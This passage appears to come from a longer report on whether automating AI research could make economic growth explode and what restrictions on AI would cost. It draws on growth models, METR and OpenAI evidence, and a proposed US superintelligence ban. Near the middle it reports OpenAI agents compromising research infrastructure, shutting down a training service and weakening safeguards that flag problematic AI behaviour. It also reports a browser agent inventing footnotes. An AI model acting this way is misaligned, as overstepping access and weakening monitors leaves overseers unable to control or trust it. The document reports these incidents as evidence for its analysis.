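Even with plenty of chips, the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time may be limited. Standard models allow for some duplicated work, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this assumption implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

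Trammell, who now leads economic research at Epoch AI, adds a limit to the standard model by assuming that society can use only as much research effort as its tools for dividing, coordinating and combining the work allow. If those tools keep up with the growing number of researchers, the standard results hold. If they fall behind the researchers but still improve faster than the technology, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

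Historical estimates of r are therefore less informative than they seem. In Trammell's model, an r below one still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above one no longer guarantees it. There is no good estimate of how quickly the tools for coordinating research improve. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents start duplicating work or getting in each other's way.

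AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together, and still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. But training a model includes calculations that need the results of earlier ones, and more chips do not shorten that sequence.

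Ord's argument about the time between generations of AI leads to a similar conclusion. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten that time. In the earlier example with r at 1.89, the tenth doubling takes less than five days. If training and testing a new model took longer than that, the equation would have stopped applying before software had improved a thousandfold.

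Ord also points out that better software in these models only adds more workers of the same ability, so the models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. If AI also became more intelligent, progress could be faster than the models imply. Trammell likewise expects AI to develop better judgement about what to study, and eventually to think in more varied ways than a human team. Neither improvement requires more researchers working at once, so either could keep research progressing after extra copies of the AI stopped helping.

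### Cheaper artificial researchers and a wider range of tasks

If people still do some of the research, whether progress accelerates depends on more than r. Tadepalli's model therefore separates AI's efficiency at the tasks it has taken over from its capability, meaning the share of tasks it can do. Tadepalli assumes that the numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed and that every task is essential.

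Making AI more efficient is not enough on its own, because people still have to do the research tasks that AI can't. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between research tasks of 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of all research tasks and people concentrate on the other half, even unlimited artificial labour raises total research only about sixfold. That limit rises only when AI can do more kinds of task.

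Making AI more capable is not enough to keep research growing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. A company might have AI that can do 99 percent of research tasks but only enough chips to run as many artificial researchers as it has people. Its research effort would double. Extending AI to the last 1 percent of tasks would not increase it further, because the company would have no more workers than before. Once AI can do most of the work, total research can keep growing only if each chip can do more of it.

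Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r, each of which compares growth in research effort with growth in something else. For efficiency returns, that is AI's efficiency, and for capability returns, it is the ceiling that human tasks impose. An explosion requires both returns to be above one, and the lower value determines how quickly progress eventually accelerates.

He combines four estimates of efficiency gains into an average of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at AI companies grew almost as fast, by about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are 1.07. He measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI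 do 60 percent of the research work still left to people. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

The capability estimate relies on the assumption that real research consists of short and long tasks in the same proportions as METR's tests. Even if each doubling automated only 30 percent of the remaining work, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, capability returns would still be about 1.4. A small error in the efficiency estimate, however, could put efficiency returns below one. Tadepalli drew a random value for each input from its published range, repeating this 200,000 times, and both returns were above one in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

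Leaving out computing power for experiments makes the model more optimistic. If experiments made up half of past research effort and their computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total stock of AI chips, research effort would have grown faster than Tadepalli assumes. Efficiency returns would then be about 0.9 instead of 1.07, and the fixed supply of experiments would slow progress further during a software-only explosion. But the model also leaves out fully automated research, and it counts judgement better than any human researcher's only as higher efficiency. An explosion that depended on either could happen even if the model's conditions were not met.

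### Evidence that AI research is accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI now contributes enough to research to sustain its own progress. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI into one score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without additional chips or people if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

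They estimate that each point has recently added about 9 percent. The estimate is based on a fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude, which had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. The fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only people's work, so each point's true contribution may be well below 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If almost all of the gain had come with the last nine or ten points, the feedback would already have reached the threshold.

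More detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the two estimates may differ because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because the company tunes its models to tests less than others do.

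Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers progress faster.

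This is strong evidence that AI has raised research effort at Anthropic, but it does not show whether r is above one. If AI doubles research effort and there is no duplication, progress is at first twice as fast whether r is 0.3 or 1.9. The difference appears only later, in whether progress slows again once companies stop adding staff and chips. Companies have kept adding both, so we cannot tell from the past year's acceleration whether it would slow.

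Software progress may have accelerated by more than the headline figure, because the index also reflects growing computing power. If better software accounted for 46 percent of earlier progress, the share Tadepalli uses for time horizons, and for all of the acceleration, it would now be improving almost three times as fast as before. But the speed-up could also be temporary, because AI may be helping mainly with the parts of research where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. If the requirements are equal, eliminating one only halves the total, and further progress depends on reducing the other.

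Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to doubt that experiments or coordination are about to stop progress. Outsiders cannot judge how strong a reason it is, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding also covers a period when Anthropic's computing power was growing, so it does not show whether progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips.

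The assessment is much weaker evidence about GDP, because tests with clear answers cover only part of what businesses need. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. The survey shows that AI's earlier progress had little effect on most firms. It does not show that faster AI research will fail to raise output, because most of the period the executives looked back on came before the acceleration that METR measured.

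## Whether research and most work can be automated without general autonomous systems

Society would lose little by giving up dangerous AI capabilities if it could still have the valuable ones. The growth models cannot show whether this is possible, because most have no separate term for generality or autonomy. That depends on what tasks make up jobs and how well each kind of AI does them.

### The tasks in a research job

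In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett examined 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They judged that six need only abstract reasoning, by which they mean work with language, logic and mathematics. These six are writing articles, applying for grants, teaching, advising doctors, conferring with health departments and standardising drug doses. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes, and planning and directing studies. The six reasoning tasks make up 40 percent of the job when weighted by the database's importance scores, but they include only one of the five most important tasks.

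Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations. Much of the work required a physical presence or complex use of a computer. They infer that AI able to replace a researcher completely would have to operate software, coordinate with colleagues, carry out long projects and handle equipment. AI with those abilities could also do most other jobs. If they are right, fully automating science would require general autonomous systems.

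This inference applies only to complete replacement. If the importance scores matched the tasks' costs, unlimited output in the six reasoning tasks would raise medical research effort by two thirds at an elasticity of 0.5, and a tool could supply that output without doing any physical lab work. Some of the eight remaining tasks, such as preparing samples, require physical work, while others, such as planning a study, require judgement and persistence, which software might acquire without a body.

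Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who work almost entirely on computers. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho divide AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating them. They rate how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

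On this scale, tool AI ends at about 3 and full autonomy begins at 5. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they warn that a list based on how people work could fail to describe how AI systems would work. For example, AI systems might never need to write a memo summarising their findings, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

Even so, the list weakens Erdil and Barnett's inference for AI research, the occupation that matters most to an intelligence explosion. A system could perform nearly all of these tasks without being able to prepare a tissue sample, though it would still need broad abilities. Denain and colleagues contrast retraining a small language model, a typical task in AI tests, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear measure of success. AI that could coordinate those projects could probably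 also run much of an ordinary office. Fully automating AI research therefore seems to require general agents for mental work, but not general-purpose robots.

### What research agents could do in 2026

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents into the same six categories and reports that use grew in every category between January and August. Writing code was the largest use in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share is weak evidence of how well the agents plan, because a plan takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

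By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These agents are general and work on their own for hours, but people choose their tasks.

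OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed without help. The figures below come from a summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
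| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone.

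In the six months to August, agents needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Still, the median researcher in an OpenAI survey would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but it is large for a system that still needs supervision.

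METR's tests suggest that AI agents can work independently on increasingly long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time horizon of "generalist autonomous" agents, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months for six years. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If their horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in a little over nine months.

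Doubling the time horizon has not always meant the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

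The gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's daily work is a more serious problem. In October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents fell by about 11 percentage points when tasks doubled in length. Extending that pattern to shorter tasks suggests that the agents completed half of the tasks that would take a person a little over two hours. On METR's tests, the equivalent length was 27 hours, more than ten times as long. The same rough calculation for OpenAI's work in March gives just under an hour. The length of real tasks that agents complete half the time would then have grown about 2.6-fold in seven months, while METR's trend implies almost fourfold growth.

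The writer Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap when he requires agents to succeed 80 percent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are then 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He concludes that such forecasts greatly overestimate AI's ability to do real research. But if the real horizon stayed 33 times shorter and doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only about 18 months behind. Naam's case for a much longer delay therefore depends on his finding that the gap is widening. Some of that widening could come from researchers giving agents messier work as the agents improve.

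Judgement is a clearer weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve AI at coding and mathematics by letting it practise on problems that a computer can mark, but nobody can quickly mark a choice of research direction. Anthropic's test of Claude's research judgement had more favourable results, but it covered only moments when a researcher had already gone wrong.

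### Testing as the next limit

AI has also saved time for scientists outside AI companies without removing the slowest parts of their work. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

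Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would raise research effort by about 18 percent if scientists spent all of that time on equally productive research. With returns to research of 0.32, the level of technology would eventually be about 5 or 6 percent higher. The growing backlogs suggest that the gain will be smaller, because some of the saved time goes into ideas that nobody has tested yet. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. A longer list of ideas still has some value, since scientists can test the most promising ones first.

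Testing in medicine, chemistry and engineering usually involves physical materials, equipment and waiting. AI can design a drug in an afternoon, but cells still take days to grow, and a clinical trial takes years to show whether patients live longer. Better reasoning helps scientists choose fewer and better experiments, but running more experiments requires more laboratory staff and equipment, or machines that can do the staff's work.

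Research and ordinary work overlap most in physical tasks. A robot that prepares samples, moves supplies and repairs equipment would be about as useful in a factory as in a laboratory. Erdil and Barnett expect that, even after AI can do all research, it will speed up science mainly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure for experiments. They also point out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines had already automated much of research by 2025 without causing an explosion of discoveries.

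AI research has so far avoided this limit because its experiments run on computers. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later. On this evidence, physical testing will probably limit AI's contribution to medicine and materials well before it limits AI's contribution to better AI.

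### Narrow tools in chip design

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes if AI does slightly more than 20 percent of chip research and nothing else. The best-known narrow system in this field is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks of circuits on a chip, a step called floorplanning. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, though some chip researchers dispute how much it improves on older placement software.

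Suppose that floorplanning makes up 2 percent of the cost of chip research. Ten narrow tools, each automating a task of that size, would bring AI's share to the 20 percent threshold. But the threshold assumes an elasticity of one, which is doubtful because once a program like AlphaChip can finish a good layout in an afternoon, running a thousand more copies of it adds almost nothing.

An elasticity of 0.5 gives a very different result. The table's last column converts the gains into years of past progress, with chip performance doubling every two years.

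| Share of chip research that AI does without limit | Left side of the explosion condition (elasticity of 1) | Eventual gain in chip performance (elasticity of 0.5) | Equivalent past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 9 months |
| 10 percent | 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 1.5 years |
| 20 percent | 1 | 3-fold | 3 years |
| 50 percent | 2.5 | 32-fold | 10 years |

If the engineers whose tasks AI took over moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the number of years of progress would double. Even then, narrow tools that did a fifth of chip research would produce about six years of progress and no explosion. So the claim that automating a little chip research is enough to cause an explosion depends almost entirely on the assumed elasticity.

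Narrow tools could probably do a good deal of chip design, because a computer can score a layout by its speed, size and power use, and a program can improve its score through repeated attempts. Decisions about what a chip should do are much harder to score. Chip research also includes new materials and manufacturing processes, which engineers have to test in a factory. If design accounted for half the cost of chip research, AI would need to do 40 percent of design work to reach 20 percent of the total.

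General models are now used in chip design too. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes how the company's models improved circuits in its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and in other processors. The company also tested them on designing a processor core from a written specification. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that the models improved the design of a coming AMD graphics chip by 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. A year's worth of development reportedly took less than five months. These figures measure the speed and quality of the work, not the share of it that AI did. But a model that can move from one design step to the next is more likely to end up doing a large share of the work than a collection of programs like AlphaChip.

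### Autonomy without generality

Narrow systems can act on their own very reliably when the job stays the same. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its specialised robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. General models are less reliable but need less preparation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated robot, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Because the two results come from different tasks, they do not show how much less reliable a general model would be at the same job.

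General systems become cheaper relative to narrow ones as the number of tasks grows. The O\*NET database describes about 1,000 occupations. If each involves 15 tasks, the number it lists for computer scientists, there are around 15,000 tasks, some of which overlap. A developer of narrow AI has to collect data, train a system and test it separately for each task. This is worth the cost for driving, which millions of people do in much the same way, but hardly for a task that a few hundred people do for an hour a week. A developer of a general model can spread the cost over all these tasks.

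Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February 2026 experiment in which a researcher at Epoch AI tried to have agents do three of his own tasks. He gives the example of preparing podcast interviews. If AI wrote better questions than the staff, the difficult part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A general system might be able to take on that new bottleneck, whereas a narrow one would still do only the task it was built for.

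Narrow autonomous systems are possible and could automate many large occupations. They are a poor way to automate nearly everything, because thousands of small tasks would never get a system of their own. This matters most if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, because the tasks left unautomated would then limit growth.

### Research without agency

AI can contribute to research without acting on its own when its answer is valuable by itself and people can check it. AlphaFold's protein structures and mathematical proofs are two examples. In 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof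 checkers confirmed a formal version. A general model may work independently for hours on such a proof, but it doesn't need to access or change anything in the outside world. Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would go further and have no goals at all.

Research on AI fits this pattern badly because its results come from running code, reading the errors, changing the code and running it again. An AI that could only give advice would leave each of those steps to a person, and OpenAI could not have used three workdays of agent time for every human workday. People can separate research from open-ended agency by choosing the questions and setting limits, but removing agency completely would lose most of the speed.

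Limiting such agents to specific tasks does not make them safe. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In October, the company reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Neither incident required an agent that could operate across the whole economy. The danger came from what the agents could access while working, so permissions and monitoring matter at least as much as the breadth of the task.

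### Turning general tools into agents

Systems that are general but not autonomous are the easiest to build, since every chatbot that waits for a question is an example. They are also the least stable combination, because a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent without a new model. The developer writes software that lets the model issue commands, returns the results to it and asks for the next step. Artificial Analysis did something similar when it connected language models to a robot.

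A competent agent is harder to build. In the February experiment at Epoch AI, Claude could write a readable article but struggled to copy an article from one website to another. OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point it held the cursor over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than ten thousand subscribers. According to one finding, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work on a visual screen than for METR's main software tasks. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon on the software tasks would correspond to three to eight minutes of work on a visual screen.

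Knowing how to do a task was thus not enough to do it. Much of the difference comes from practice, in which developers let a model attempt long tasks and reward it for success. A society that allowed general tools but stopped this training would face much weaker agents. The protection would be partial, because training for coding and mathematics also teaches a model to plan and correct itself. The length of on-screen tasks that models could complete was also doubling about twice a year. Anyone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could add the missing practice for far less than the model cost to build.

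### The same agents in a bank and an AI laboratory

Separating AI research from ordinary work is difficult for a similar reason. OpenAI's agents mostly help its researchers by writing code, finding faults and watching for problems, which programmers at a bank also do. Developers cannot remove those skills from a model without making it much less useful to businesses. A society that wants agents in banks but not in AI research therefore has to restrict where people use them.

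Such a restriction has a practical basis, because research on the most advanced models also requires large computing clusters, unpublished training code and the results of earlier experiments, none of which a bank's AI agents have. The boundary is less clear for work that serves both AI research and ordinary business, such as making software run faster on a given chip.

AI is currently weakest at the abilities that full automation of AI research needs beyond ordinary software work, such as choosing a direction or inventing a useful test. Agents could therefore take over a large part of office work before they could run a research programme without people. The interval between the two may be short, since OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

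## What each kind of restriction would cost

A government could bar AI from certain kinds of work, reserve a share of all work for people, stop machines from taking over new tasks, or forbid systems that act on their own. The economic cost of each rule depends on what AI would have done without it, so the same rule can cost little in one growth model and a great deal in another. In the tables below, a dagger (†) marks figures calculated from the published formulas, and the rest are the studies' own results.

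### Barring AI from research

Barring AI from a sector removes that sector's term from the sum in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition, so AI must do a larger share of the remaining work for growth to explode. The last column of the table shows the total increase in artificial labour, after all feedback, that follows from an initial increase of 1 percent. It assumes an economy below the threshold, where AI does 10 percent of the tasks in every permitted sector.

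| Where the rule bars AI | Share of all other tasks needed for an explosion | Total increase after an initial 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 percent | 4.0 percent† |
| Software research | 15 percent† | 2.9 percent† |
| Production | 15 percent† | 2.9 percent† |
| Chip research | 40 percent† | 1.3 percent† |
| Software and chip research | 65 percent† | 1.2 percent† |
| All research | 100 percent (borderline)† | 1.1 percent† |

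By this measure, a ban on automating software research removes little of the feedback, but a ban that also covers chip research removes most of it. A ban on automating any research leaves only the economic loop. Growth could still be fast if machines were cheap, but it would not keep accelerating without further technological progress.

These thresholds assume that AI does the same share of tasks in every permitted sector, but it does far more in software research than in chip factories or hospitals. If AI did all software research, growth would explode with almost no automation elsewhere. A ban would raise the share needed elsewhere to 15 percent. Davidson and colleagues simulated a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else, and the economy reaches a singularity after about six years. A ban would lower the left side of the condition from 1.33 to 0.33, and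 growth would not explode until AI did three times as much of the other work.

The ban's effect also depends on how general AI is. The model assumes that an improvement discovered in software research makes AI better at everything. If AI is narrow, a system that gets better at writing training code might be no better at designing chips or driving lorries. Software research would then not affect the threshold for the rest of the economy, which would be 15 percent with or without the ban. Software could still improve itself, but the resulting system would be excellent at AI research and have few other uses.

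Chip research would remain important even then, because a faster chip can run every kind of AI. Barring narrow AI from chip research would still raise the threshold from 15 to 65 percent. Today's research agents run on general models, so in practice a ban on automating software research would reduce growth more than it would if AI were narrow. Companies could also assign automated researchers to improve chip-design software, which would connect the two sectors again.

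All these thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of one. With a lower elasticity, growth cannot explode until machines do every task, and a ban on automated research matters mainly because it slows the automation of new tasks.

### Reserving tasks for people

If a law permanently reserved 5 percent of the economy's work for people, it would barely affect whether growth explodes at an elasticity of one, because AI would still do far more than the 13 percent of tasks that explosive growth requires. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where the elasticity is below one, the same law would prevent explosive growth, and growth would eventually slow to about 0.5 percent a year.

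But output could still rise a lot before that happened. The table applies their weak-link formula to reserved tasks with different shares of costs, assuming unlimited machine output in all other tasks. The last two columns also assume that labour initially earned 60 percent of income, and that everyone moves into the reserved tasks and is equally productive there.

| Share of costs reserved for people | Output multiple, σ = 0.3 | Output multiple, σ = 0.5 | With all workers moved, σ = 0.3 | With all workers moved, σ = 0.5 |
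|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7.2† | 100† | 430† | 6,000† |
| 5 percent | 3.6† | 20† | 43† | 240† |
| 20 percent | 2.0† | 5† | 6† | 15† |

An economy growing by 18 percent a year would become 3.6 times as large in about eight years and 20 times as large in about 18 years. A 5 percent reservation would therefore have little effect at first and then stop growth almost completely. If workers could move into the reserved tasks, the limit would be much higher, and the economy would take 15 years longer to reach it at either elasticity.

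The cost also depends on which tasks the law reserves for people. Reserving work in power stations would limit the rest of the economy, but reserving work in kindergartens would not, if it is supplementary in Restrepo's sense. A society that wanted to keep some work for people at low cost could reserve services people value for the human contact, and let machines produce energy, materials and more machines.

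### Freezing automation

A stricter rule would let existing machines improve but forbid them to take over any new tasks. Jones and Tonetti examined this rule by freezing automation in 1950 and found that at least 87 percent of later TFP growth disappeared. In agriculture, the loss was only 28 percent. Capital's share of income there was already high, at about 66 percent in 2021, and machines improved only 3.2 percentage points a year faster than people.

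The 87 percent figure covers 73 years, and as Jones and Tonetti point out, a later freeze leaves less time for the loss to accumulate. Their equations give a rough estimate for a freeze that began today. If machines kept their 3.6-point advantage and capital's share would otherwise have stayed at 42 percent, TFP would be about 0.6 percent lower than without the freeze after four years, 3 percent after ten, 17 percent after 25 and 41 percent after 50.† The loss starts small because capital's share falls only gradually under the freeze, to about 8 percent after 25 years.

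That estimate assumes automation would otherwise have continued at its historical pace. A freeze would cost much more if AI were about to automate work faster. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent. Giving up the whole gain would leave GDP about 2, 8 or 24 percent lower.† In their survey of 10,980 US adults, the median answers implied a gain of about 8 percent. A complete freeze would give up this expected gain, though a freeze that allowed AI to assist workers would preserve part of it.

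A freeze would protect office workers at the expense of investors, electricians and builders. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises by about a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI.† Owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 34 percent higher in other occupations, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

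### Forbidding autonomous agents

A ban on autonomous agents would leave US output in 2045 about 39 percent lower than with agents at RAND's median growth rates, and about 72 percent lower on its mean figures.† The loss might take some years to appear. In most of RAND's simulations, the economy with agents starts to pull ahead within 10 to 15 years. Both figures probably overstate the cost of such a ban, because RAND's tools help only researchers. If tools made every worker 30 percent more productive and agents grew as RAND expects, the loss at median growth would be closer to 22 percent, or somewhat more if people working alongside agents used the same tools.†

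The exact wording of the ban could matter more than the choice of economic model. As in Ide and Talamàs's model, the cost of a rule that let agents finish jobs and refer only the exceptions to a person would fall as AI improved, but the cost of a rule that required a person to approve every step would not.

### How the time horizon changes the ranking

The table compares a ban on AI in research with a ban on AI in production. The 2030 figures come from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The long-run results come from the explosion condition, assuming that AI does 20 percent of the tasks in every permitted sector.

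| Rule | Effect on output by 2030 | Long-run prospect (left side of the condition) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | none | explosion after about nine years (1.51) |
| No AI in research | less than 1 percent lower | no explosion (0.20†) |
| No AI in production | about 24 percent lower† | explosion, but later (1.31†) |

By 2030, barring AI from production would reduce economic output far more than barring it from research. Over several decades, the ban on research could eliminate nearly all of AI's economic gains, because growth would never take off, whereas growth would still accelerate if AI were barred only from production.

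Part of this reversal comes from differences between the models rather than the passage of time. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5 and leave out most of the ways research speeds up automation, so their model cannot produce explosive growth. They also assume that new ideas make people more productive but do not improve machines, and note that this choice would matter more over longer periods. Davidson and colleagues include the feedback from research to automation and set the elasticity at one.

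Restrepo's formula covers both bans, and banning AI in production lowers output more at every horizon. If computing power grows by 20 percent a year, output without AI in science is 65 percent lower after 20 years and 87 percent lower after 40.† Without AI in production, it is 97 percent lower after 20.† Economists therefore disagree about which restriction would reduce output more in the long run, but in both models a complete ban on AI in research would eventually eliminate most of the gain.

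The estimate that a research ban would cost less than 1 percent by 2030 also assumes that the ban would not slow AI progress, although METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. If a ban slowed AI enough to move the economy from the extreme to the substantial scenario, GDP in 2030 would be about 18 percent lower.† A ban could still have this effect in the little time that remains, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027. The short-run cost of a ban on automated AI research would be small only if companies could build the most useful systems of the next few years without automated research.

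### What the proposed laws would cover

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

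*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, not just systems that greatly exceed it. General artificial workers would meet that definition, at least for mental work. If replacing ordinary labour would drive most growth, the bill would prevent most of AI's long-run contribution to growth. The bill also covers systems that developers could "easily" modify to reach that level. This could include some general tools, because turning a capable chatbot into an agent takes relatively little work.

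The bill goes further by banning systems with "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, explains that the bill lists six such traits and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models could already do both, so by their description the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use.

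Banning a capability would reduce economic growth much more than banning a use. The same agents speed up AI research and write software for banks, so a law that prohibited any model capable of AI research would have much the same effect as a ban on autonomous agents, and would also remove some assistive tools. Reason reports that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would therefore have a reason to stay well below the legal limit, and the economy would lose some systems that the law was not meant to cover.

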